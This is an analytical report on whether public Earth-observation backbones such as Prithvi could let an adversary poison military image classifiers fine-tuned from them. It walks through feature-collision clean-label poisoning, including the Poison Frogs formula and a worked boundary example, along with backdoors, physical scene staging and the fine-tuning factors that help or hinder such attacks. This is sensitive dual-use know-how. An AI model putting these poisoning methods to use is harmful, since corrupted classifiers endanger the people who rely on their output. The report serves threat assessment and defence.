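# Public Earth-observation foundation models and the poisoning of military models fine-tuned from them

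## How a poison could reach a military image model

Earth-observation foundation models are large neural networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery so that others can adapt them to narrower tasks, such as mapping crops or recognising vehicles. Many, including the Prithvi family, can be downloaded free with their weights, the numbers set during pretraining. A military may build on such a model, and its adversaries may download the same file. The security concern is data poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training examples. An adversary who has the military's starting model can calculate in advance how that model will represent a given picture, and can design training pictures accordingly.

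Researchers have measured parts of this threat, mostly on everyday photographs and civilian satellite scenes. The full military scenario is an inference that combines their results.

### From download to deployment

A hypothetical defence ministry wants software that sorts overhead images of vehicles by type, such as cargo truck or missile launcher. Its engineers download a public backbone, the pretrained part of the model, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features. The ministry then collects images with its own drones and satellites, and its analysts label each one. The engineers use these labelled images to train a head, a small part added to the backbone that predicts the vehicle type from the features. After testing, the ministry deploys the model on unlabelled images.

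Building on a public backbone is routine engineering. *TerraTorch* (2025) describes a toolkit in which users pick a backbone from a registry that includes Prithvi, then attach a decoder and a head. The decoder matters for pixel-by-pixel tasks such as mapping; for a plain classifier, "head" can stand for everything the defender adds. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that the use of pretrained models is spreading from civilian to military AI because military developers often cannot manage without them. This shows demand for such models, but not that any fielded system contains a public Earth-observation backbone.

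Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller labelled dataset. The ministry can freeze the backbone and train only the head, or train both, which is called end-to-end fine-tuning. *Location Is All You Need* (2026) compares both methods on Prithvi and two other models, along with a lighter variant of the frozen approach in which engineers extract and store the final features once, then train a small decoder on them. Storing features can save a lot of space and computation. In *GeoJEPA* (2025), the stored features from one backbone took up 0.5% of the space of the image library, and the researchers no longer had to run the backbone about 200 times per image.

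Whether the ministry freezes the backbone or fine-tunes it end to end matters a great deal to a poisoner. A frozen backbone has exactly the same weights as the public file, whereas end-to-end fine-tuning changes them by an amount the attacker can only estimate. The evidence is split on which a sensible defender would choose. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for Earth-observation models, reports that full fine-tuning consistently beat frozen backbones, by margins that varied from model to model. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026), which tests models on outlining farm fields, found the two equivalent within a narrow tolerance in 9 of 12 comparisons where training and test images came from the same region. In Kenya, full fine-tuning did better for both models. The recipe in *OlmoEarth* (2025) combines the two methods, freezing the backbone for the first 20% of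 training and then updating everything, so a poison calculated on the public file would match the backbone at first, but the backbone would then drift away from that file.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks are classified by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's backbone weights. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows only part of the system, such as its architecture (the arrangement of its layers). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines white-box more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. An attack by someone who knows the model but not the data is therefore gray-box. Under NIST's definition, the ministry's adversary has only gray-box knowledge even with the right backbone, because the ministry keeps its images private.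 The first definition of white-box suits a question about backbones better because it concerns only the backbone weights.

An attacker without the victim's weights has to compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim's model. Public backbones make good surrogates because so many people start from the same few. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that an attacker unsure which standard model a victim used can design poisons against a whole collection of them. Keeping the ministry's choice of public backbone secret therefore gives some protection, but perhaps not much.

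### Poisons, false labels, triggers and altered inputs

Clean-label poisoning corrupts a model through training images whose labels a careful human would agree with. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the trained model to misclassify one particular image, the target, and otherwise behave normally. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* through feature collision, which makes a training image of one class have nearly the same features as a target of another class.

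Suppose the adversary wants the model to classify a certain launcher as a cargo truck. The poison is a picture of a truck, correctly labelled "truck", whose features are close to those of the launcher's picture. A head trained on it may learn to classify pictures with similar features as trucks, including the launcher's. Goldblum and colleagues consider the method well suited to a frozen backbone with a new head, because the poison's features then do not change during training.

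Several other attacks produce a wrong answer too, and they ask different things of the attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker changes before training | Who decides the label | What the attacker changes at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label targeted poisoning | Some training images | An honest labeller | Nothing |
| Mislabelled data | Labels | The attacker | Nothing |
| Backdoor | Training images, and usually their labels | Usually the attacker | Adds a trigger |
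| Adversarial example | Nothing | An honest labeller | The image itself |

Mislabelling is the crudest method. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the labels can simply add mislabelled examples, so research on targeted poisoning concentrates on attackers who lack that control. The ministry's own analysts assign its labels, so the attacker would need an insider or a break-in.

A backdoor trains a model to respond to a trigger, a pattern that must appear again in the images the model processes when in use. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) blended a faint trigger image into satellite scenes and changed each poisoned scene's label to the next class on the list. The resulting models classified ordinary scenes normally but misclassified those containing the trigger.

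Liezenga and colleagues tested a backdoor on detectors of military vehicles, using a visible patch as the trigger and false labels on the patched images. The attack needed many poisoned images. With a fifth of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the target receives the class the attacker chose) never exceeded 10%. With 40% poisoned, it reached 52.2% on one detector, but that detector's score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, and the researchers doubted that the attack would go unnoticed. The successes are also hard to attribute to the patch, because the poisoned detectors often misclassified unpatched images at a similar rate.

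Adversarial examples alter the input image when the model is used and do not affect its training. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that most such attacks on remote-sensing classifiers change pixel values directly, and it proposes imitating atmospheric effects instead.

Targeted poisoning differs from the other attacks in the last column of the table, which makes it attractive to an attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020) stresses that the attacker needs no control over what the model receives once it is in service. The launcher's crew would not have to carry a patch or do anything else when the launcher is imaged.

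### Staging the scene

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can deliver image files. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list open datasets, web scraping and outside vendors as possible routes, and Shafahi and colleagues imagined an attacker leaving pictures online for a scraper to find. A ministry that collects images with its own sensors avoids these routes. Tampering with the files after collection also looks hard. Liezenga and colleagues call injecting invisible noise unrealistic in a military setting, given the security around both data and imaging equipment.

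The remaining route is to change the physical scene that the defender's sensors record. Without breaking into any system, the attacker places, paints or moves things in areas the defender photographs. The defender then chooses which images to keep and labels them correctly.

Armed forces already practise part of this. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes Chinese military writing on "counter-data" operations, which include inserting corrupted examples into an opponent's data and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, decoy guns and imitation unit signatures drew fire from an opposing force with AI-assisted targeting, which exposed that force's firing positions. The decoys fooled a system already in service and were not meant to enter training data. Bresnick and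 Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue more generally that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. These sources document the intent, but there is much less evidence that anyone can stage a scene precisely enough to poison a chosen model.

The closest experiment comes from driving research. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to recognise traffic lights in one simulated town, where it was 99.57% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 65.51% in a second town, which gave the operator a reason to fine-tune it on local images and the attacker a chance to poison them. While the car was collecting data, the attacker used electronic billboards beside some of the lights to show a different animal for each colour. The attacker did not alter the traffic lights, and every label was correct.

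After fine-tuning, the attacker swapped the animals around. Accuracy fell from 98.25% to 77% with billboards at 3 of the 37 lights, to 62% with 18, and to about 34% with all of them. Retraining only the last layers gave partial protection. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy at those lights was 73.7%, compared with 62.4% when the whole network was retrained. So an attacker who controls only scenery can corrupt a fine-tuned model even when the data is labelled honestly, at least in simulation.

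This attack, however, required the billboards to be present again when the model was used, and it aimed to degrade the model's answers generally, so it was not targeted poisoning. It worked because the network learned a coincidental association between animals and colours, not through feature collision, and the attacker could exploit that association without knowing any of the network's weights. An adversary satisfied with this kind of attack gains no obvious advantage from a public backbone.

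### What has to hold

An adversary may want the model to misread one particular launcher as a truck, without adding anything to the scene when the launcher is imaged. For this to work, the ministry has to collect the poison, keep it, and label it as the attacker expects. The poison's features have to survive imaging and preprocessing. The ministry's backbone also has to match the attacker's copy, and the launcher has to look much as the attacker predicted.

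An attacker has little control over which images are collected. A truck park arranged to poison a model has no effect unless a sensor passes over it and someone then picks that image for the training set. Zhao and colleagues observe that deep learning uses too much data for anyone to inspect every sample, which helps an attacker poisoning a web-scale dataset. A specialised military set may be small enough to check by hand; the one TNO assembled for its experiments had 1,456 images. But a single poisoned image would probably have more influence in such a small set.

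An analyst who spots a staged scene and tags it "decoy" may give the ministry a useful training example, which works against the attacker. Maurin (2026) argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that a fake signature may work on first exposure, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it as fake. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and founded a company that makes decoys. He presents the effect of decoys on automated classifiers as a hypothesis.

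Photographing a pattern also changes it. *Narcissus* (2022), a backdoor study that extended its attack to physical objects, reports that hues shift, pixels drop out, and the angle, rotation and background vary. The ministry's cropping and resizing then alter the image further. Features that collide on the attacker's computer may therefore no longer collide when the image enters training.

Public weights help the attacker only with the backbone, not with anything else on the list. The attacker can use them to predict what features a given image will have, provided the ministry used that release and left it frozen or nearly frozen. The weights do not help the attacker get an image into the training set, control its label, or ensure that the launcher appears again at the right angle.

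That last requirement is stricter than earlier studies suggest, because they mostly tested their poisons on the same target image they had used to compute them. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave a leading method one view of a car and tested the poisoned models on other views. The attack worked mainly when the known view fell within the range of angles under test. Digitally transforming the known picture to imitate other views did not help. A modified method that used a small set of views did better, succeeding 54.92% of the time on objects whose background and lighting varied. An attacker who can photograph the launcher from many sides, as its owner can, therefore has a much better chance than one with a single picture.

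Nearly all of these experiments edit the training pictures digitally, pixel by pixel, which someone arranging a physical scene cannot do. Even *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which uses a real object as the trigger, adds invisible digital changes to the poisoned training images. A pixel edit can shift an image's features a long way while the picture looks the same to a human, so the analyst still labels it correctly. Paint, netting and parked vehicles shift the features by changing what the analyst sees. Pixel edits are usually kept invisible, but staged changes can be in plain view, as Patel and colleagues' billboards were, provided the analyst still labels the truck a truck. The more the truck resembles a launcher, though, the more likely the analyst is to call it a launcher or a decoy. The digital experiments cannot measure how much room a real backbone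 leaves between the point where the truck's features nearly match a launcher's and the point where the analyst stops calling it a truck.

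## The Prithvi model and other public backbones

An attacker needs the same backbone as the ministry to predict the features of a staged truck. Prithvi is one of the best-documented public candidates. NASA built it with IBM, and NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026) dates the first version to late 2023. That version was trained only on images of the United States. Its successor, Prithvi-EO-2.0, was released in December 2024 and was trained on images from around the world.

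### How Prithvi works

Prithvi-EO-2.0 is a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list using the others. Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues (*Prithvi-EO-2.0*, 2024) trained two versions, with about 300 million and 600 million weights, on NASA's Harmonized Landsat and Sentinel-2 archive, which merges American and European satellite images into one series. Each pixel covers 30 by 30 metres of ground. The model uses six bands of light: blue, green, red and three in the infrared. Each of the 4.2 million training samples contains four images of the same area, about 7.7 kilometres across, taken at least a month apart.

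These images had no labels. The team used a masked autoencoder, which hides parts of an image and learns to fill them in. An encoder turns the visible patches into features. A decoder then predicts the missing pixel values from those features and placeholders for the hidden patches. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. Afterwards, users keep the encoder as their backbone and replace the decoder with one for their own task. The features therefore reflect whatever helped to fill gaps in images with 30-metre pixels. They probably capture the outlines of fields and the seasonal colours of vegetation, but not the shapes of trucks, which are smaller than a pixel.

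Anyone can download Prithvi's weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and its code from GitHub. Its Apache 2.0 licence does not exclude military use. The satellite archive is also public, so an adversary can obtain the same weights, software and type of imagery as the ministry. NASA's Rahul Ramachandran estimated that users had downloaded the two geospatial versions 50,000 to 60,000 times by May 2025, but NASA knows little about who uses them or for what purpose.

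The name "Prithvi" covers several versions of the model. It comes in two sizes, and some versions also take the date and coordinates of each image as inputs. IBM Research's *Leading the way in open Earth observation AI* describes "small" and "tiny" versions for satellites and phones. An attacker who learned only that the ministry used Prithvi would still have to work out which version it used, or design a poison that works on all of them.

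### Prithvi in orbit

The best-known reuse of Prithvi so far is a civilian test in space. Andrew Du of Adelaide University, who led the test, told NASA in 2026, "If Prithvi weren't open source, I would have to train my own foundation model." Training the 300-million-weight version took Szwarcman and colleagues about 21,000 GPU-hours, or roughly eleven days on 80 GPUs. That much computing is a serious obstacle for a university group but not for most defence ministries, so for them a public backbone is more a convenience than a necessity.

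The full Prithvi model was too large for the satellite hardware. In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) shrank it from 1.2 GB to 73 MB by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The small version performed about as well on five tasks, including flood and landslide mapping. But it has its own weights and represents each patch with 256 numbers instead of 1,024, so a poison computed on the public Prithvi file would have to transfer to it, even though it was distilled from that file.

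The team then froze the small backbone and trained only the heads on images from Kanyini, an Australian satellite whose pixels cover 75 metres. This raised the share of Kanyini image tiles that the model correctly classified as cloudy or clear from 39.77% to 97.22%. Cloud detection is an easy task, but the result suggests that a frozen backbone can work with a sensor quite unlike the ones it was trained on. Operators also have a practical reason to leave the backbone unchanged once a model is in orbit, because bandwidth to the satellite is limited and, as NASA notes, adding a task takes only a small extra decoder.

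According to the team's paper, the model ran in orbit on the International Space Station but not on Kanyini, although NASA describes tests aboard both. A technical fault ruled out testing on Kanyini in orbit, so the researchers used a replica of its hardware on the ground. On the space station, the model processed images uploaded from Earth because of a camera fault.

### The main alternatives

Most of Prithvi's competitors also have public weights, but their licences differ. *GEO-Bench-2* lists the training data, resolution and licence of several of these models. The American research institute Ai2 publishes OlmoEarth under its own licence, according to the download page for *OlmoEarth v1 Nano*. The software company Voxel51 reports that this licence bars military use. IBM Research, a competitor of Google's, describes Google's AlphaEarth as a closed model.

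| Model | Public weights | Public training images | Pixel size in training | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 (NASA and IBM) | Yes | Yes | 30 m | No limits on field of use |
| TerraMind (IBM and the European Space Agency) | Yes | Yes | 10 m | No limits on field of use |
| Clay v1 (the non-profit Clay) | Yes | Yes | 1–30 m | No limits on field of use |
| Satlas, aerial version (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | 1 m | Any, with attribution |
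| OlmoEarth (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | 10–30 m | Reportedly no military use |
| DINOv3, satellite version (Meta) | Yes | No | 0.6 m | No arms-export activities or prohibited military uses |
| AlphaEarth (Google) | No | Yes | 10 m | Google's own environment; users receive features |

Meta trained the satellite version of DINOv3 on 493 million commercial images from Maxar. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) requires users to avoid any activity subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on defence exports, and "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes". The second restriction could cover all military use, or only military uses that trade rules already forbid. The first restriction alone would deter many American defence contractors. Meta could still give a ministry separate permission.

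The largest satellite version of DINOv3 is on Hugging Face as a single 26.9 GB file, timm's *vit_7b_patch16_dinov3.sat493m*. Its licence restrains a law-abiding ministry far more than an adversary, and is unlikely to deter one planning to poison a military model.

AlphaEarth is different because Google keeps its weights private. Customers receive embeddings, which are features Google has already computed for each place, in some cases only once a year. An attacker cannot run the model on a planned scene to see what features it would produce. Yearly features are also of little use to a ministry tracking launchers that move every night.

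### Why pixel size matters

A launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 36 square metres. That is 4% of one pixel in Prithvi's training images and about a third of one in an image with 10-metre pixels. The pixel's colour mixes the launcher with the ground, and the launcher's shape is lost. In DINOv3's satellite images, which have 0.6-metre pixels, the launcher covers about 100 pixels, and that may be enough to tell it from a cargo truck. A square wheat field 200 metres wide covers 400 pixels even when the pixels are 10 metres wide, and the infrared bands help to distinguish wheat from other crops.

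The models trained on coarse images can still process sharper ones. Szwarcman and colleagues report that Prithvi beat six other Earth-observation models across tasks with pixels from 0.1 to 15 metres. But some general-purpose vision models do better than Prithvi on sharper images. *GEO-Bench-2* ranks 14 models that were fine-tuned end to end. On images with pixels smaller than 10 metres, DINOv3's satellite version ranked first, followed by three models trained on ordinary photographs. TerraMind came seventh, and the larger Prithvi eighth. TerraMind ranked first on images with pixels of 10 metres or more.

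A larger comparison a year later gave a similar result. Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, tested 100 models using the same procedures. On four datasets of aerial and very high-resolution satellite images, the best Earth-observation model scored 1.5 to 4.0 points below the best general-purpose or DINOv3 model. The DINOv3 version pretrained on web images matched or beat the version pretrained on satellite images on all four datasets. Neither benchmark includes military vehicles, but these are the closest published tests on the kind of imagery the ministry would use.

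So the most open Earth-observation models are poor candidates for recognising launchers. They suit larger objects, some of which also interest armed forces. One *GEO-Bench-2* dataset covers electricity substations in 10-metre images, and IBM Research mentions ship detection among the uses outside teams have proposed for TerraMind. Clay and the aerial version of Satlas were trained on sharper images, but ranked sixth and ninth on the sub-10-metre tasks.

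A ministry that wanted both strong results on sharp images and a permissive licence might choose ConvNeXt, a general vision network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Two versions placed third and fourth in the same ranking, and both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. ConvNeXt's weights are as public as Prithvi's, so the poisoning problem would remain. The shared backbone in a military vehicle classifier may therefore well be a general vision model rather than an Earth-observation model.

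### How users adapt a backbone

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular compromise between freezing a backbone and fine-tuning all of it. It leaves the original weights in place and trains small additions to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by W, a table of weights with d rows and d columns. LoRA trains two smaller tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, and the layer then uses W + BA in place of W. This means training 2dr numbers instead of the d² that full fine-tuning would change. For d = 1,024 and r = 16, that is 32,768 numbers instead of 1,048,576, or about 3% as many.

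The share of trained weights can be even smaller over a whole backbone. In *Low-Rank Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models for Wildfire Mapping Using Sentinel-2 Data* (2026), the added weights came to 1.03% of Prithvi's encoder and 0.51% of TerraMind's. Such small additions can still change the features a lot, because each layer with an addition gives a different output from its public version, and the differences can build up from layer to layer.

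*Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (Marti Escofet, Blumenstiel and colleagues, 2025) compared the three approaches on the 300-million-weight Prithvi. It scored each by mean intersection over union, on which a perfect map scores 100. This is the area that both the prediction and the truth assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over all classes.

| Task | Labelled training images | Frozen backbone, linear head | LoRA | End-to-end fine-tuning |
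|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 252 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 90.1 |
| Burn scars | 524 | 83.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Cashew plantations in Benin | 1,350 | 27.3 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| Crop types in South Africa | 3,000 | 27.3 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| European land cover | 4,690 | 31.3 | 38.8 | 37.4 |
| Average | | 51.6 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Freezing the backbone lowered performance by only two points on floods but by more than fifty on cashew plantations. LoRA nearly matched end-to-end fine-tuning on average and used 73–93% as much memory. A frozen backbone suits a poisoner best, but an engineer looking only at these results would rarely choose one.

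The comparison puts frozen backbones at a disadvantage, though, because the head was a single linear layer. A better head can make up much of the difference. In *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation*, the frozen and fine-tuned versions of Prithvi used the same decoder of 2.75 million weights. On Indian fields, the frozen version scored 0.982 and the fine-tuned one 0.985, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The frozen version had about 1/110 as many trained weights. Marti Escofet and colleagues found that, with larger decoders, freezing was adequate for mapping water but still reduced accuracy on crop types.

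Better decoders may also complicate the attack by using features from intermediate layers of the backbone. The larger decoders that Marti Escofet and colleagues tested take features from four points, including three intermediate layers. If a poison resembles its target only in the final features, such a decoder might receive quite different features for the two. The simple classifier in the ministry example uses only the final features, so it lacks this protection.

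The frozen model failed on Kenyan fields, which made up about 0.1% of the pixels. With only 155 training images, it labelled almost everything as empty land. A launcher in a wide satellite scene is just as rare, so a ministry searching whole scenes for vehicles would have reason to fine-tune the backbone. Rarity is less of a problem if the ministry first cuts out each vehicle and then classifies the small image. Frozen backbones can classify whole images well. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, the web-trained DINOv3 with a linear head classified 95.7% of images correctly, compared with about 87% for TerraMind.

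Militaries often have to operate in places where they have few labelled images. Marti Escofet and colleagues tested a comparable situation by training models on floods elsewhere and then mapping floods in Bolivia. The score for end-to-end fine-tuning fell from 90.1 to 82.1, slightly below the frozen backbone's 83.2, while the score for LoRA fell only to 87.6. This gives a ministry preparing for an unfamiliar theatre a reason to prefer LoRA to end-to-end fine-tuning.

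End-to-end fine-tuning and LoRA both change the distances on which feature collision depends. End-to-end fine-tuning halved the average distance between an image's features and those of the nearest training image on the flood data, but increased it on European land cover. LoRA increased the distance on both datasets, although a plot of the features showed that images from the same region still clustered together. Distances calculated with the public file are therefore an unreliable guide to distances in the finished model. The measurements used ordinary images, so they do not establish whether a poison would still collide with its target after tuning.

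Even a fully frozen backbone can produce features that an attacker does not expect, because engineers usually rescale pixel values before an image enters the network. By default, Lehmann and colleagues rescaled each band using its average and spread in the training images. Switching to the statistics from the model's pretraining changed scores by up to 37.5 points. An attacker with the right backbone would therefore also need the ministry's rescaling figures. If these come from private images, the attacker would have to estimate them, perhaps from similar public imagery.

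Lehmann and colleagues' software stores each image's features in advance and reuses them to train a linear head with 40 different settings. Accuracy is the same as for any frozen backbone with the same head. This arrangement is the most predictable for a poisoner, because the features stay fixed for as long as the ministry uses the stored copies.

These models can learn a new task from few labels, which may help an attacker somewhat. *Planet in a Program* reports that Prithvi can learn to find floods or burned land worldwide from as few as 500 examples. Du and colleagues found that their frozen model still performed strongly with a quarter of the available labels. One poisoned image would be 0.2% of a set of 500, compared with 0.005% of a set of 20,000.

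### Evidence of defence interest

On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced GeoNeMo, an open toolkit for building software agents that analyse satellite data. It includes tools for tuning foundation models to specialised tasks. Casterline (2026), in *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence*, names the large American defence contractor Leidos, the satellite operator Planet Labs, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, among the organisations "exploring" satellite workflows with GeoNeMo agents. NVIDIA is also working with Clay and other non-profits on open Earth-observation models.

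The announcement links defence contractors and public models to the same toolkit, but it does not say that Leidos or MITRE has tuned a specific backbone. The uses it lists are civilian, such as disaster response and infrastructure planning. Its closest reference to defence is a statement by MITRE's Alex Philp, who mentions geospatial intelligence and "advanced capabilities" for MITRE's sponsors. Those sponsors include the Pentagon, but he does not describe a military system.

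There is firmer evidence that armed forces are buying automated image analysis. *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland's military has contracted the Polish company SATIM to supply such software. SATIM specialises in radar images, which can be taken through cloud and in darkness. Prithvi does not accept radar input, but TerraMind, Clay and OlmoEarth do. The contract is not evidence that SATIM uses any of these models, since a company can train its own network or start from a general vision model.

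Nothing above establishes whether any military has fine-tuned a public Earth-observation backbone or put one into service. Anyone can download Prithvi without stating a purpose, and a military that adopted a public backbone would have good reason not to disclose which one.

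## One poison against a frozen network: the 2018 Poison Frogs experiment

In *Poison Frogs*, Shafahi and colleagues tested feature collision first on a frozen backbone, the easiest case for the attacker, and then on a network that the victim retrains end to end. Their attacker, like the ministry's adversary, knows the backbone's weights but has not seen the training images.

### The formula

The attacker starts with two pictures: the target, t, such as the launcher, and the base, b, which is an ordinary picture of the class the attacker wants the model to answer with, such as a truck. If f(x) stands for the features that the backbone computes from a picture x, the poison is the picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

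‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and the target's, found by subtracting one list of numbers from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. It is zero if the two lists are identical. The second term is the squared distance between the poison's pixels and the base's. It keeps the poison looking like a truck, so that an honest analyst labels it "truck".

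The number β sets how much weight changes in pixels get relative to mismatches in features. The attacker needs an intermediate value. With β at zero, the launcher's own picture would be a perfect solution, but the analyst would label it "launcher". The solution for a very large β would be the original truck picture, which is harmless.

Such in-between pictures can exist because a backbone discards most of its input. InceptionV3, the network in the main experiment, normally takes 268,203 numbers (299 × 299 pixels in three colours) and reduces them to 2,048 features. Many different pictures therefore have nearly the same features, and the attacker looks for one that still resembles the base.

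But a close match can leave visible traces. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out that the first term pushes every feature of the poison to match the target's, which puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on one picture. When they altered pictures of hooks to match a fish's features on several networks at once, a fish's tail showed in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. This is one reason later attacks, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, surround the target with several poisons instead of matching it with each one.

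### Why the boundary moves

A linear head divides feature space with a straight boundary and classifies each image by the side it falls on. The poison's features lie among the launchers, but its label is "truck". To fit that label, the head has to move its boundary until the poison is on the truck side. The target is not in the training set, so nothing in training keeps it on the launcher side.

Suppose a backbone produces only two features, x and y (x now stands for a feature, not a picture). Two trucks, class A, have the features (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two launchers, class B, have (4, 0) and (4, 1). The line separating the classes is commonly chosen to have the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest examples. That line is x = 2, two units from every example. The target is a launcher at (4, 3), on the launcher side of the line, so the clean head classifies it correctly.

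The attacker now adds a picture labelled "truck" at (4, 2.9), which is 0.1 from the target and on the launcher side of the old boundary. The line through the truck at (0, 0) and the poison is y = 0.725x, and every truck lies on or above it. The nearest launcher is at (4, 1), and the parallel line through that point is y = 0.725x − 1.9. The new widest-margin boundary runs halfway between these lines, at y = 0.725x − 0.95, and is turned about 54 degrees from the old one. At x = 4 its height is 1.95, so the poison at 2.9 and the target at 3 are both above it, on the truck side.

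The collision does not have to be perfect for the attack to succeed. Zhu and colleagues give the general condition that the target must be closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary. In the example, these distances are 0.1 and about 0.77.

Adding one more clean launcher, at (4, 4), stops this attack. The poison now lies between the launchers at (4, 1) and (4, 4), so any straight boundary that puts both launchers on one side puts the poison there too, and no line classifies all six examples correctly. A soft-margin classifier, which allows mistakes but penalises them according to their size, returns to the boundary x = 2. It misclassifies the poison but still classifies the target correctly, even though the two points nearly coincide.

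A third feature can make the attack work again. Suppose this feature, z, is 1 for the target and 0 for every clean training image. The poison copies the target's features, so its z is also 1. The widest-margin boundary is now the plane x − 4z = 2. The value of x − 4z is 4 for the three clean launchers, and 0 for the clean trucks, the poison and the target. The head therefore classifies all six training examples correctly, using z to separate the poison from the clean launchers. It again classifies the target as a truck, because the target has the same features as the poison.

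### Dogs and fish

The main experiment used 2,048 features instead of three. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, had already devised the test. They froze all but the last layer of InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish using 900 pictures of each. They reversed the model's answer on 57% of the 591 test pictures it had classified correctly by imperceptibly altering one training picture for each. Altering two raised this to 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one. Their method estimates how each training picture influences the answer, so the attacker needs the victim's training set.

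Shafahi and colleagues used feature collision instead, which needs only the backbone. They refined each poison until it was closer to the target than any two training pictures were to each other, or until they reached a fixed number of steps. They then added the poison to the 1,800 clean pictures and trained a new head on all 1,801. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different test picture as the target, and it succeeded every time.

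The poisoned models were also confident, giving the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test pictures, initially 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. The average loss is about two of the 1,099 pictures, one of them presumably the target. A ministry that checked only overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the poisoning.

The success rate stayed at 100% when the researchers limited the change in each pixel value to 2 on a scale of 255. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. The researchers therefore suggest that the attack may work even if the victim trains the head with poorly chosen settings.

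Koh and Liang measured how far such small pixel changes moved an image's features in their own attack. Each altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in features. A defender who compares features might therefore spot a poison that an analyst looking at the images would miss.

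### More features than examples

Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. They attribute theirs to the head having 2,048 trainable weights, more than the number of training examples (1,801).

The worked example helps explain this. With two features, one clean launcher at (4, 4) made the poison impossible to fit. In general, a linear head with d features can fit any set of labels on up to d + 1 examples, provided that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. The 1,801 pictures were within this limit, so the head could always fit the poison, and the clean pictures could not block it. The target was close enough to the poison to receive the same label.

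The attack can still work above the limit. When the researchers added 900 cats, bringing the training set to 2,700 clean pictures, a single poison still succeeded against each of the 100 targets they tried. They attribute this to the head having a separate set of weights for each class, 6,144 in all. Having that many weights does not guarantee a fit, because a third class would not help the head separate the truck at (4, 2.9) from the launchers on either side of it. More likely, the clean labels were easy to fit because cats, dogs and fish already form distinct groups in InceptionV3's features, which left the head enough freedom to fit one odd example.

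Many fine-tuned Earth-observation models would fall within the limit or near it. *NeuCo-Bench* (2025), an Earth-observation benchmark, recommends 1,024 features as a practical default, and the 300-million-weight Prithvi has the same number. A vehicle classifier with 1,024 features and 500 labelled images would be well within the limit, while TNO's 1,456 images would be somewhat over. The version of Prithvi that ran in orbit has only 256 features, so 500 images would be nearly twice its limit. Mapping tasks are different because each labelled pixel or patch counts as an example, so a few hundred scenes can supply many thousands of examples.

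Frozen backbones are also most useful when there are few labels. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) tested frozen satellite features on a crop-mapping benchmark, using between 1% and 100% of the labels. A linear head on these features matched or beat networks trained from scratch at every label fraction. A ministry with few labelled images therefore has a good reason to use a frozen backbone, the setup in which a single poison is easiest to fit.

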